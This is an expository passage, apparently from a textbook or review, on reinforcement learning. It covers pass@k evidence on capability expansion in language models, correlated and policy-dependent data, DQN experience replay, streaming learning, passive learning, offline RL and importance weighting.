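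The researchers could check every step, and found that the model had learned to combine rules, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". It reused these valid shortcuts on new problems. A model trained only to copy its own successful answers found fewer of them and made many invalid jumps. Copying a successful answer reproduces any mistakes in it, whereas GRPO also compares it with failed answers and discourages steps that are more common in the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues saw a similar gain when Qwen3-4B learned to simplify logic circuits. The model partly learned to finish within a limit, which Yang would count as changed behaviour, but it did so with steps that had never appeared in its training data.

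Results on more practical tasks also suggest this. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. Within 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 85.7 percent of 300 problems before reinforcement learning and 96.3 percent after. The trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier version didn't, and failed one that the earlier version had solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the earlier version may be able to solve some of those 33 problems, but very rarely.

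The measured expansion is smaller for agents that search for information. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training raised the share of questions solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 percent on one group of questions, but made no difference on a set of mathematics problems outside the training data. *KARL* (2026) found that two attempts by a trained search agent beat 16 by the base model, and took this as a sign of new capabilities, but greater reliability would produce the same result. If training raised a pass rate from 5 to 40 percent, at least one of two attempts would succeed 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for 16 attempts before training.

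*PRISM* (2026) similarly tracked programming problems that a model had never solved before reinforcement learning, and found that their pass rate climbed steadily. However, a measured pass rate of zero can't distinguish an absent ability from a rare one. A model with a true pass rate of 2 percent would still fail 128 times in a row about one time in 13. Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a rate of 0.2 percent.

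The two sides may be describing different stages of training. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning applied directly to a trillion-parameter base model, which began to solve new problems in an early phase and then became more reliable on them over a long one. The outcome can also depend on outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested which problems were at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on 20 solutions from a teacher model, and then ran GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the new solution methods came from the teacher, this is better evidence that a model can get past the limit with help than that it can discover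 new methods from reward alone.

### Pretraining as a substitute for exploration

Most of this research assumes a model that already succeeds occasionally. Initial training on text provides those first successes, which removes much of the need for novelty bonuses like those used in Montezuma's Revenge. For example, a model that has read millions of proofs rarely has to discover proof by contradiction by chance.

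Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make the dependence precise with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)},$$

the largest factor by which the best policy $\pi^*$ raises the probability of any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. If the base model gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts and the best policy always gives it, $C$ is 1,000. For the combination lock and a policy that chooses at random, it is about a million. (Their best policy also pays a penalty for moving away from the base model, with a weight of $\beta$.) For a simplified class of models, they prove that the number of answers an algorithm has to sample is at least of the order of

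$$\min\{C,\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that someone has to score, which matters when a person or a slow experiment does the scoring. It can't remove the cost of generating them.

According to *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a model is unlikely to cover good answers to a task unless its training text covers them reasonably well. This fits the experiments with invented tasks. The letter-string model could discover its shortcuts because it had practised the individual rules, and Abdulsalam and colleagues found that changing how those rules appeared in its early training changed whether the shortcuts emerged.

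## Successive observations that resemble one another

A robot that spends an hour in the kitchen receives a long run of images of the same kitchen. These images are temporally correlated, meaning that observations close together in time are statistically dependent. This correlation makes the data redundant, because the last image shows little that the earlier ones didn't. It also leads a neural network to overwrite what it learned elsewhere.

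Overwriting happens because the network uses the same weights everywhere. Suppose the correct value is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the office, and each estimate is the sum of a shared weight and a weight for that room, all starting at 0. An hour of training in the kitchen raises the shared weight and the kitchen weight to 0.5 each. The kitchen estimate is now correct, but the office estimate has risen to 0.5. An hour in the office then lowers the shared weight and the office weight by 0.25 each, which corrects the office estimate but reduces the kitchen estimate to 0.75. If the robot trained on a random mixture of images from both rooms, the two estimates would approach their correct values together. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a severe form of this problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference.

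### Effective sample size and mixing time

The cost of redundancy can be calculated. Suppose the robot records an image every 18 seconds and moves between the kitchen and the office once an hour on average, so the chance of a move after any image is 1 in 200. If 1 stands for the kitchen and 0 for the office, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.99, and values $k$ images apart have a correlation of $0.99^k$. For a long series of $n$ values with variance $\sigma^2$ and neighbour correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

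$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1}\rho^k\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$, this is 199 times the variance for independent samples. The effective sample size, the number of independent samples that would give an equally precise average, is therefore $n/199$. A million images are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones, roughly the number of times the robot changes rooms while recording them.

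The factor of 199 applies only to quantities that change as slowly as the room does. If the wheels slip independently at each step, a million steps provide a million independent samples of slipping. The robot can therefore learn a lot about its wheels from an hour in the kitchen while learning very little about the building.

Mixing time measures how long it takes for a process's starting state to have little effect on its current state. It is commonly defined as the number of steps until the probabilities of the possible states differ by at most 1/4 from their long-run values, whatever the starting state. A robot that is in the kitchen now will be there $k$ images later with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.99^k$. This probability falls to 0.75, which is 1/4 above its long-run value of 0.5, after 69 images, or about 21 minutes. A robot that changed rooms only once a day would have a far longer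 mixing time.

### A guarantee for dependent data

Mathematical guarantees for deep Q-learning have usually assumed that the training samples are independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, assume instead that the dependence fades exponentially. Their measure of dependence, $\tau(k)$, indicates how much knowing the past changes the prediction of a sample $k$ places later, and they require

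$$\tau(k) \le C e^{-ck}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $c$. They then treat each round of training as a regression problem, in which the network learns to predict the average target for every state and action.

With $n$ dependent samples per round, an upper limit on the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-s/(2s+2d)}$, compared with $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$ for independent samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent $s$ measures how smooth the target function is, and $d$ is the number of dimensions it depends on. If $s$ is 1 and $d$ is 2, halving the limit takes 16 times as much data when the samples are independent and 64 times as much when they are dependent.

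Correlation may hinder real learning less than the theorem suggests. In the two-room example, the penalty for correlation is a factor of 199 however long the series is, whereas the theorem's penalty grows with $n$. The effective sample size in the proof is about $n/\log n$, a much smaller reduction than the theorem's penalty, so some of that penalty may come from the method of proof.

The theorem also requires the data to come from a single unchanging policy, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. It covers only samplers that preserve the order of the data and never pick the same transition twice, which excludes the sampler DQN normally uses. In measurements on three small tasks, Halgryn and colleagues found that dependence faded slowly in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and faster in the other two. Their sampler, which draws blocks of consecutive transitions,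 reduced the dependence in training batches but did not remove it.

### The DQN algorithm

Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in the early 1990s. The agent stores its transitions and trains on random samples of them, much as the two-room robot could mix images of the kitchen and the office. The 2013 Atari agent used replay without a target network. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, added the target network to produce the deep Q-network, or DQN. The algorithm works as follows:

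1. Create an empty replay memory for a million transitions, a network $Q$ with random weights, and a copy $\hat Q$ of the network for computing targets.
2. Choose an action from the values in $Q$ by the epsilon-greedy rule, lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
3. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the next screen. The last four screens together serve as the state.
4. Store the transition in the replay memory, overwriting the oldest one if the memory is full.
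5. Draw 32 transitions at random from the memory.
6. For each of them, compute the Q-learning target with $\hat Q$, or use the reward alone if the episode ended there.
7. Adjust the weights of $Q$ to reduce the squared differences between its estimates and the targets.
8. After every fixed number of updates, copy the weights of $Q$ into $\hat Q$. Return to step 2.

Replay consists of steps 4 and 5. Without them, the agent would train on each transition as it occurred and then discard it, as in ordinary Q-learning. The memory covers about 18 hours of play, so a batch may combine screens from many different games. If the agent trains after every step, as in the published pseudocode, it uses each transition 32 times on average before overwriting it.

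Mnih and colleagues give three reasons for using replay. It uses each transition more than once, it makes the updates less variable by breaking up correlated sequences, and it averages the training data over many earlier policies. They also limited the size of updates by clipping each reward and each error to the range −1 to 1.

### The replay ablation

Mnih and colleagues trained agents on five games with replay and the target network each switched on or off, to see how much each contributed. They trained every agent for 10 million frames and tried three learning rates for each combination. The scores below are the highest averages the agents reached, as rounded in course slides from Duke University (2025), which credit David Silver, who helped develop DQN.

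| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Removing replay from the full agent lowered the score by 97 percent in Breakout, 86 percent in Enduro and 61 to 66 percent in the other three games. Removing the target network lowered the score less in every game except Seaquest, where it fell by 72 percent. These figures may understate the instability, because an agent that learned to play and later collapsed would still be credited with its best score.

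The ablation shows that DQN needed replay, but not which of replay's effects mattered. Without a replay memory, an agent learns from transitions in the order they occur, uses each one fewer times and can't average over transitions from different episodes. Any of these differences could account for part of the drop in performance.

### What replay leaves unsolved

Shuffling changes the order of the data but adds no information. In the two-room example, a batch of 32 consecutive images is equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, while 32 images drawn at random from a million are equivalent to almost 32, so each update represents the whole building far better. But the million images in the memory are still equivalent to only about 5,000 independent ones, and shuffling them can't provide images of a third room. The samples also aren't i.i.d., because they all come from one recorded history,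 which changes as the agent adds new transitions and overwrites old ones.

A large memory also contains old data, which came from earlier and usually worse policies. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) varied the size of the memory and the age of its contents separately, testing Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 14 Atari games. In the standard setting, the memory held a million transitions, and the oldest came from the policy of 250,000 updates earlier. The median score fell by 57 percent when the oldest data were ten times older and rose by 17 percent when they were a tenth as old. Enlarging the memory to 10 million transitions while keeping the age of the oldest data at 250,000 updates raised the score by 18 percent.

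These comparisons also change how much new data the agent collects. If a memory of a million transitions is replaced every 250,000 updates, it takes in four new transitions per update, but if it is replaced every 25,000 updates, it takes in 40. The advantage of the fresher memory may therefore come partly from having more data. Many later agents make more updates per step so that they need less data. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) reports that top-performing agents now commonly make four or more updates per step, compared with one update every four steps in the standard Rainbow setting.

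Engineers also use replay when training language models. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) describes a method that stores groups of answers for GRPO and reuses a group only if it is still compatible with the current model. Older groups failed this check more often, but some of the newest failed too, so age alone did not reliably predict compatibility.

### Parallel environments

Another remedy is to run several copies of the environment at once and train on data from all of them. Suppose eight robots explore eight identical buildings independently, and each contributes four consecutive images to a batch of 32. The batch is then equivalent to about 8.1 independent images, compared with 1.1 if a single robot supplied all 32. Because the data are fresh, this method also suits on-policy algorithms, which can't easily reuse old transitions. In 2016, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used parallel copies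 in place of replay in an algorithm called A3C.

Training on language-model answers has a similar advantage. The tokens within an answer depend on one another, but a batch usually contains answers to many unrelated prompts, so a model is unlikely to spend an hour on one mathematics problem unless it is working as an agent on a long task.

Basnet (2026) points out in *Not All Transitions Matter* that running parallel copies of the environment multiplies the memory and processing needed. Basnet tested a less demanding approach with PPO on five standard control tasks. The agent collected experience from one environment, calculated the advantages from the complete record, and then left a random share of the transitions out of the update. Dropping about 25 percent of them made no difference to the final reward.

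If neighbouring transitions have a correlation of 0.99, dropping a random quarter of them lowers the average correlation between the remaining neighbours only to about 0.987, and the effective sample size by only 0.2 percent. This suggests that the agent can do without the dropped transitions because they were almost entirely redundant, rather than because dropping them breaks up the correlation, as Basnet concludes. The experiment is only weak evidence of redundancy, however, because an agent with independent data might also manage with a quarter less.

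Two other versions skipped transitions before calculating advantages and added the skipped rewards to the reward of the next stored transition. Both worked on CartPole but failed on a simulated moon landing, where the agent could no longer match rewards to the actions that had earned them.

### Learning without storage

A household robot can't train in several copies of its house at once, and a small device may have no room for a replay memory. Such agents can instead use streaming learning, in which they update from each transition as it arrives and then discard it. Q-learning and SARSA were designed to work this way, but streaming learning usually failed with deep networks. Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues call this failure the stream barrier in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024).

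The researchers ran tests on 58 Atari games and 50 continuous-control tasks, such as making simulated robots walk. They reduced the storage of three leading algorithms to a single transition and tried 30 settings for each algorithm on every task. Even with the best setting for each task, median performance was close to that of random actions. Q-learning and an older actor-critic method also failed when combined with deep networks. As the researchers enlarged the storage again, performance generally recovered, though not steadily.

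Stream-X keeps the data in their original order and makes each update safer. The agent rescales its observations and rewards using running averages, so that a game with scores in the thousands doesn't produce larger updates than one with scores of 1. The network standardises the values inside each layer (layer normalisation) and starts with few connections between units, which reduces interference between unlike inputs. The agent also uses eligibility traces, which need no stored transitions.

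Stream-X also limits how far any weight can move. If $u$ is the change that the learning rule proposes for a weight $w$, the optimiser keeps a slowly fading record $v$ of the largest recent proposal and divides by it:

$$v \leftarrow \max(\beta v, |u|), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\frac{u}{v + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how slowly the record fades, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because $v$ is never smaller than $|u|$, the weight can't move by more than $\alpha$. Suppose the proposals are usually about 0.1 in size and one of them is 50. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the usual change is 0.01 and the outlier moves the weight by 5. With the Stream-X rule and $\alpha = 0.01$, the outlier moves it by at most 0.01. The outlier also shrinks later updates until the record returns to its usual level, which takes about 620 steps with $\beta = 0.99$.

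With one fixed setting for each algorithm, Stream-X often performed about as well as methods that learn from stored data. The effect of removing a single ingredient depended on the task. A simulated humanoid needed layer normalisation and rescaled observations, while a four-legged robot's performance collapsed without the optimiser. In the driving game Enduro, removing any ingredient other than the optimiser made little difference.

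One of the algorithms, Stream-Q, learned a simple version of Pong on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. In a 500,000-step run, it won about 45 percent of its games in the first 50,000 steps and 97 percent in the last 50,000. A replay memory of a million of its small images would have needed about a gigabyte.

Later work has addressed other weaknesses of streaming agents. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses step sizes based on how much an update changes the network's output rather than how far it moves the weights. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) adds a memory of past observations, which earlier streaming agents lacked.

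A streaming agent still uses each transition only once, which wastes data. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, tried to get more from each one by also training the network to predict its own internal description of the next few states. Simply adding this task made training unstable, which they attribute to correlated samples that push the network in the same direction again and again. They therefore keep a running average $m$ of earlier prediction gradients and remove the part of each new gradient $g$ that points along it:

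$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g \cdot m}{m \cdot m}\,m.$$

If past gradients have pointed along $(1, 0)$ and the new one is $(3, 1)$, the network learns only from the component $(0, 1)$. With this correction, and another for agents that use the original Stream-X optimiser, the prediction task improved results on three collections of games. The method stores a handful of recent states, so it isn't purely streaming, but they take up far less space than a replay memory.

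### Streaming learning on robots

Streaming learning should suit robots whose surroundings change, because stored experience can go out of date. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot by switching the floor between high and low friction every 2 million steps. Their streaming agent recovered after each change and did better on later visits to the same floor. The performance of SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a memory of a million transitions, collapsed after the first change and never recovered. Outdated data can't fully explain the failure, because SAC's memory refilled completely between changes. Smaller memories helped at some stages but didn't restore its ability to adapt.

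The researchers also trained a physical four-legged robot to face a given direction, using its camera and joint sensors, while people and other machines moved around the laboratory. The robot made large errors at first but held the direction closely after ten hours. They did not compare the algorithm with any other on this robot. In a separate 2024 study, Gautham Vasan and colleagues trained a robot arm and a small wheeled robot from scratch without a replay memory.

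Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, took simulated robots that had already learned their tasks through batch training. They then made a sudden change, such as locking one leg of a four-legged robot, and let the robots continue learning one transition at a time. The table gives success rates after the change for the streaming method with the highest peak and for the better of two batch versions of PPO.

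| Change | Before adapting | Streaming, peak | Streaming, average | Batch PPO, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, one leg stuck | 6.0% | 96.8% | 74.7% | 49.2% |
| Walking robot, goals moved | 0.0% | 84.8% | 43.6% | 8.8% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube, goal moved | 0.0% | 78.4% | 23.3% | not tested |
| Humanoid carrying a box, joints impaired | 8.0% | 24.8% | 12.2% | not tested |

The peak results are flattering, because the robot arm's success rate later fell to around 20 percent. An engineer would have had to stop the learning at the right moment to keep the best result. A third test with the walking robot simulated a slippery floor by using a negative friction coefficient, which no real floor has. All the results are averages over only five runs.

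### How far correlation was the obstacle

Stream-X weakens the explanation, suggested by the success of replay, that streaming agents fail because their data are correlated. Its data are as correlated as before and arrive in the same order. Changing the optimiser made a similar difference for the walking robot with a stuck leg. A streaming agent with Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, reached a peak success rate of 19 percent, while one with the original Stream-X optimiser reached 94 percent. The second agent also used eligibility traces, so the optimiser may not account for the whole difference, but neither change made the data less correlated.

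Correlated observations probably destabilized training in combination with badly scaled updates. One large error can disturb the whole network, and a run of similar errors can push it far in one direction before the agent sees anything different. Replay limits both effects by averaging over varied transitions, and Stream-X limits the size of each step. Nilaksh and colleagues found instability when they added a prediction task, which suggests that correlated data can still cause problems even in a network with most of these protections.

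A cleaner test would train two agents, both without eligibility traces, on the same recorded transitions. Each agent would learn from the transitions one at a time, using each once, but one agent would get them in the original order and the other in random order. Any difference in what they learned would come from order alone. The experiments with larger and smaller memories can't separate out the effect of order, because they also change how often the agent reuses its data and how old the data are.

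The redundancy remains whichever optimiser is used. A robot that has spent an hour recording images of a kitchen still has to go to the office to get information about it, and its own policy determines when it goes.

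## Observations that depend on the agent's own actions

An agent's policy determines which states it visits, and therefore which data it learns from. In episodes of $T$ steps, the average share of time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ is

$$d^\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P_\pi(S_t = s).$$

This is the policy's state distribution. Every update that changes $\pi$ can also change $d^\pi$, and with it the data for the next update.

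Small changes in an agent's behaviour can greatly change the data it collects. Suppose the robot reaches a workshop only if it makes 100 correct moves in a row, and each move is correct with probability 0.99. It gets there in 37 percent of episodes. If training raises the probability to 0.999, it gets there in 90 percent, so more than twice as many episodes include observations of the workshop.

Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) use a guessing game in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* to show how the choice of data limits learning. The learner looks for a hidden rectangle by testing whether points lie inside it. If it tests only points within a fixed square, it can learn only the part of the rectangle inside that square, however many points it tests. Similarly, a robot that never enters the workshop can't learn what is in it. The paper reviews methods that plan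 a robot's path so that the time it spends in each area matches a distribution the designer has chosen.

### Correlation and drift

Dependence on the policy and temporal correlation usually occur together, so they are easy to confuse. They can be told apart by varying the policy and the order of the data separately. In the table, a robot moves between a kitchen and an office, and its program trains on batches of 32 recent images.

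| | Images in the order recorded | Images in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy, half its time in the kitchen | Long runs of one room, with equal time in each overall | About 16 kitchen images per batch throughout |
| Policy that shifts from 50 to 90 percent kitchen | Long runs of one room, increasingly the kitchen | About 16 kitchen images per batch at first, about 29 later |

A fixed policy in an unchanging building gives correlated data, but the distribution becomes stationary once the starting point stops affecting it. Shuffling then makes the batches nearly i.i.d. If the policy changes, shuffling still removes most of the correlation within a batch, but the distribution keeps drifting. A larger replay memory slows this drift by mixing in data from older policies. Language-model training usually resembles the lower right cell, since a batch contains answers to unrelated prompts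 but the model that writes them keeps changing.

### The left-or-right example

Mnih and colleagues described in 2013 how this dependence can create a feedback loop. If an agent's highest-valued action is to move left, most of its training data come from the left-hand side of the screen. If the highest-valued action then switches to moving right, most of the data come from the right-hand side.

The switch can be abrupt. Suppose the agent has only these two actions and acts at random 10 percent of the time. If it values left at 0.501 and right at 0.500, it goes left 95 percent of the time. An update that lowers the value of left by 0.002 reduces that share to 5 percent. The network then trains almost entirely on the right-hand side, and because both sides share weights, this training can change its estimates for the left, with little new data to correct them. Mnih and colleagues warned that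 such loops could trap the network in a poor solution or make its weights diverge, which was one of their reasons for using experience replay.

### How acting on a mistake corrects it

The same dependence can also help correct mistakes. Suppose a player thinks one gambling machine pays 0.9 on average when it really pays 0.3, and correctly values a second machine at 0.6. The player chooses the first machine because of the mistake, and each pull provides evidence against it. If every pull pays the average of 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.587 after seven pulls, and the player switches to the second machine. If the player had instead undervalued the first machine, they would have had no reason to try it, so correcting an underestimate takes exploration.

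Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call this process corrective feedback and show that bootstrapping can break it. Unlike the gambler, who learns from actual payouts, an agent that bootstraps learns from its own estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is wrong, more visits to the current state only move its estimate closer to the wrong target.

Suppose a hallway leads to 16 rooms, and the robot enters one of them in each episode. The robot updates the hallway's value in every episode, but each room's value in only about 1 in 16. Early in training, most hallway updates use room values that the robot has not yet corrected. If the values are stored in a table, the room values eventually become accurate, and then the hallway's value does too. With a neural network, the frequent hallway updates also change the weights used to compute the room values, and may undo corrections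 to them.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on small problems where they could calculate the true values. They gave the learner every possible transition, to rule out poor exploration as a cause of failure, and varied only the weight of each one. When the weights followed the agent's own visits, the value error sometimes rose for long periods, and it tended to rise most in the states the agent visited most. Learning from true values showed the opposite pattern until it converged. Weighting by a replay memory led to poor final solutions less often, but training could still become unstable after the agent had reached nearly the best possible return.

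They also proved that for one family of problems with $2^H$ states, the number of rounds of Q-learning grows at least in proportion to $\gamma^{-H}$. This growth is exponential in $H$ but slow at common discount factors. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 20$ (about a million states), $\gamma^{-H}$ is only about 8. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is.

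Their remedy, DisCor, estimates how wrong each target is likely to be and gives more weight to transitions with reliable targets. In the building, this means learning the rooms before the hallway. DisCor's final success rate was 50 percent higher than SAC's on a set of robot-manipulation tasks.

### The tandem experiment

Researchers can measure how much an agent gains from acting for itself by giving its data to a second learner that never acts. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney took this idea from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Held and Hein gave two kittens the same visual input, but only one kitten controlled the movements that produced it, and only that kitten developed normal visual skills.

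Ostrovski and colleagues paired two Double DQN agents with identical architectures but different random starting weights. The active agent played an Atari game and stored its transitions. Both agents trained on the same batches of these transitions in the same order, for 200 million steps of play. The passive agent played only in separate tests and did not learn from them.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn, although the active agent learned from the same data. The same happened on simpler control tasks and with a different agent that had a memory. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of the states in the active agent's replay memory, averaged over the Atari games. They usually agreed on the value of the active agent's preferred action, but agreed less on the values of the other actions.

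The data contain little about the actions the active agent doesn't prefer. If it has 18 actions and acts at random 10 percent of the time, it takes each of these about once in 180 visits to a state. The passive network has to extrapolate their values from sparse evidence, and overestimating one of them is enough to change what it does. If the active agent overestimated an action, it would try that action and get data that exposed the error. The passive network doesn't get this correction, because its data come from the active agent, which doesn't share its error.

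An agent learning from another agent's data also did badly when both started with the same weights. In a second version of the experiment, the forked tandem, the researchers trained one agent normally and then copied it. They froze the original, which kept playing to generate data, and trained only the copy. The copy started with a good policy and learned from data produced by that same policy, yet its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. When it trained instead on the original's last million transitions, its performance declined more slowly but in much the same way.

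The researchers then examined three possible causes: bootstrapping, the data distribution and function approximation.

| What they changed | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping: it used the active agent's targets | It no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but most of the gap in scores remained |
| Bootstrapping: the forked copy learned from complete returns | Its prediction error fell, but its play still collapsed |
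| Data: the active agent took more random actions | Its score came much closer to the active agent's |
| Data: the game sometimes repeated the previous action | Little change, since this added no new choices |
| Data: it had a larger replay memory | It fell behind more slowly |
| Data: 10 to 20 percent came from its own play | The gap shrank substantially |
| Data: half came from its own play | The gap disappeared |
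| Function approximation: it trained only the last of five layers and shared the rest | It performed about as well as the active agent |
| Function approximation: it made more updates on the same data | It did worse |

The deadly triad requires bootstrapping, so it cannot explain the failure in the test with complete returns. There the copy had an ordinary supervised problem, predicting the returns of a fixed policy, and its predictions were accurate on the states and actions in its data. Its errors were in the values of rare actions. These errors barely affect the average prediction error, but they determine what the agent does.

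Another test supports this explanation. When the passive network learned to reproduce the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent didn't take, the gap shrank greatly and vanished in some games, though it remained in others. Much of what the passive agent lacks is therefore information about the other actions, which evaluative feedback doesn't give.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the failure comes mainly from a flexible network extrapolating from a fixed data distribution, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution, unless something else constrains the network. Their evidence comes from agents that choose the action with the highest estimated value, so a single overestimate can change what the agent does. It is weaker evidence about methods that adjust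 a policy directly.

### Learning from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, every learner is in the passive agent's position. A hospital may have years of treatment records but can't let a program experiment on patients, so the program has to learn from a fixed dataset that other decision-makers produced.

A common remedy is pessimism about actions that the data don't cover. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 left turns at a junction with an average return of 0.6 and no right turns, and the network estimates that turning right is worth 0.8. Ordinary Q-learning would turn right. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty that lowers the values of actions missing from the data, so the agent turns left unless the penalty is too weak. If turning right really is worth 0.8, the agent never learns this. Other methods keep the policy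 close to the one that produced the data, or use a learned model of the environment to generate the missing transitions.

Larger and more varied datasets help too. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2020 that agents could learn Atari games well from the complete record of another agent's training, about 200 million transitions. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that their passive agents did worse mainly because the agents sampled from a memory of one million transitions.

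More data doesn't solve every task, however. In 2025, Seohong Park and colleagues tested offline methods on hard simulated tasks with datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Many methods stopped improving well below the best possible performance. They identified long horizons as the main obstacle, and methods that shortened the horizon did much better. With 50-step targets, for example, information about a reward 1,000 steps away passes through about 20 bootstrapped estimates instead of 1,000, so fewer errors can build up. Another 2025 method, *Flow Q-Learning*, first learns the full range of actions in the data and then favours those with high estimated values. It performed strongly across 73 simulated tasks.

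Language models can learn well from a fixed set of good answers, but training on a fixed set of bad answers is more likely to be unstable. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on a fixed set of answers to Countdown, a number puzzle. Training was stable only when right answers had a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0, and it became unstable when wrong answers had negative weights.

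One explanation is that a log-probability has no lower limit, so every pass over a dataset that contains a wrong answer lowers that answer's probability again, even after the model has stopped giving it. These repeated updates also change weights that good answers depend on. In on-policy training, an answer whose probability has fallen to 0.001 appears only about once in 1,000 attempts, so training rarely lowers it further.

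### Networks that stop adapting

An agent that gathers its own data avoids the passive agent's problem, but it has to keep learning as the data change. Neural networks can become worse at this over time, partly because they overfit to early experience, which comes from the agent's worst policies.

Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case in 2022 with a simulated four-legged robot. After the agent had collected its first 100 transitions, they trained it on them for 100,000 updates and then let it continue normally. It still could not learn the task after collecting hundreds of thousands of new transitions. They called the tendency to rely too heavily on early experience the primacy bias. To counter it, they reset part or all of the network at intervals but kept the replay memory, so that the new weights could learn from everything collected so far.

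A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things, without any such burst of training. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to tell two kinds of image apart. The network reached 89 percent accuracy on an early task but only 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. Every image had a correct label, so neither reward nor exploration caused the decline. The team found similar declines in reinforcement-learning agents that trained for a long time. To counter the loss, they proposed continual backpropagation, which repeatedly replaces a few of the least useful units with new random ones.

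Growing weights are one cause of this loss. If a set of weights has a length of 1, a sideways step of 0.01 turns it by about 0.6 degrees. At a length of 10, the same step turns it by only 0.06 degrees, so the network adapts more slowly. Many recent designs therefore control the size of the weights instead of resetting them. Hojoon Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent whose weights and internal signals stay at a fixed length could match or beat the best existing methods on 57 control tasks.

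### Training on answers from an older model

Language models have a different problem with changing policies, because they often train on answers from a slightly older version of themselves. Engineers accept this because waiting for the longest answer in each batch would leave expensive processors idle. Some systems also make several updates on each batch, so the later updates use answers generated before the earlier ones.

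If the older version gave a certain kind of answer 40 percent of the time and the current one gives it 10 percent of the time, uncorrected training counts it four times too heavily. The importance weights described earlier correct the proportions. With $\mu$ for the policy that wrote answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the weight is

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

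and the corrected gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[w(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

In the example, the weight is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The average is then correct, but a few answers may get enormous weights. The effective sample size of a batch of $B$ answers is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i^2}.$$

If seven of eight answers have a weight of 1 and the eighth has a weight of 20, the batch has an effective sample size of only about 1.8. Capping the largest weight at 8 raises this to about 3.2 but slightly biases the average.

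Long answers make the problem much worse. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. For answers of 10,000 tokens, the effective size of a large batch is then about 37 percent of its actual size. At a standard deviation of 0.02, it is below 2 percent.

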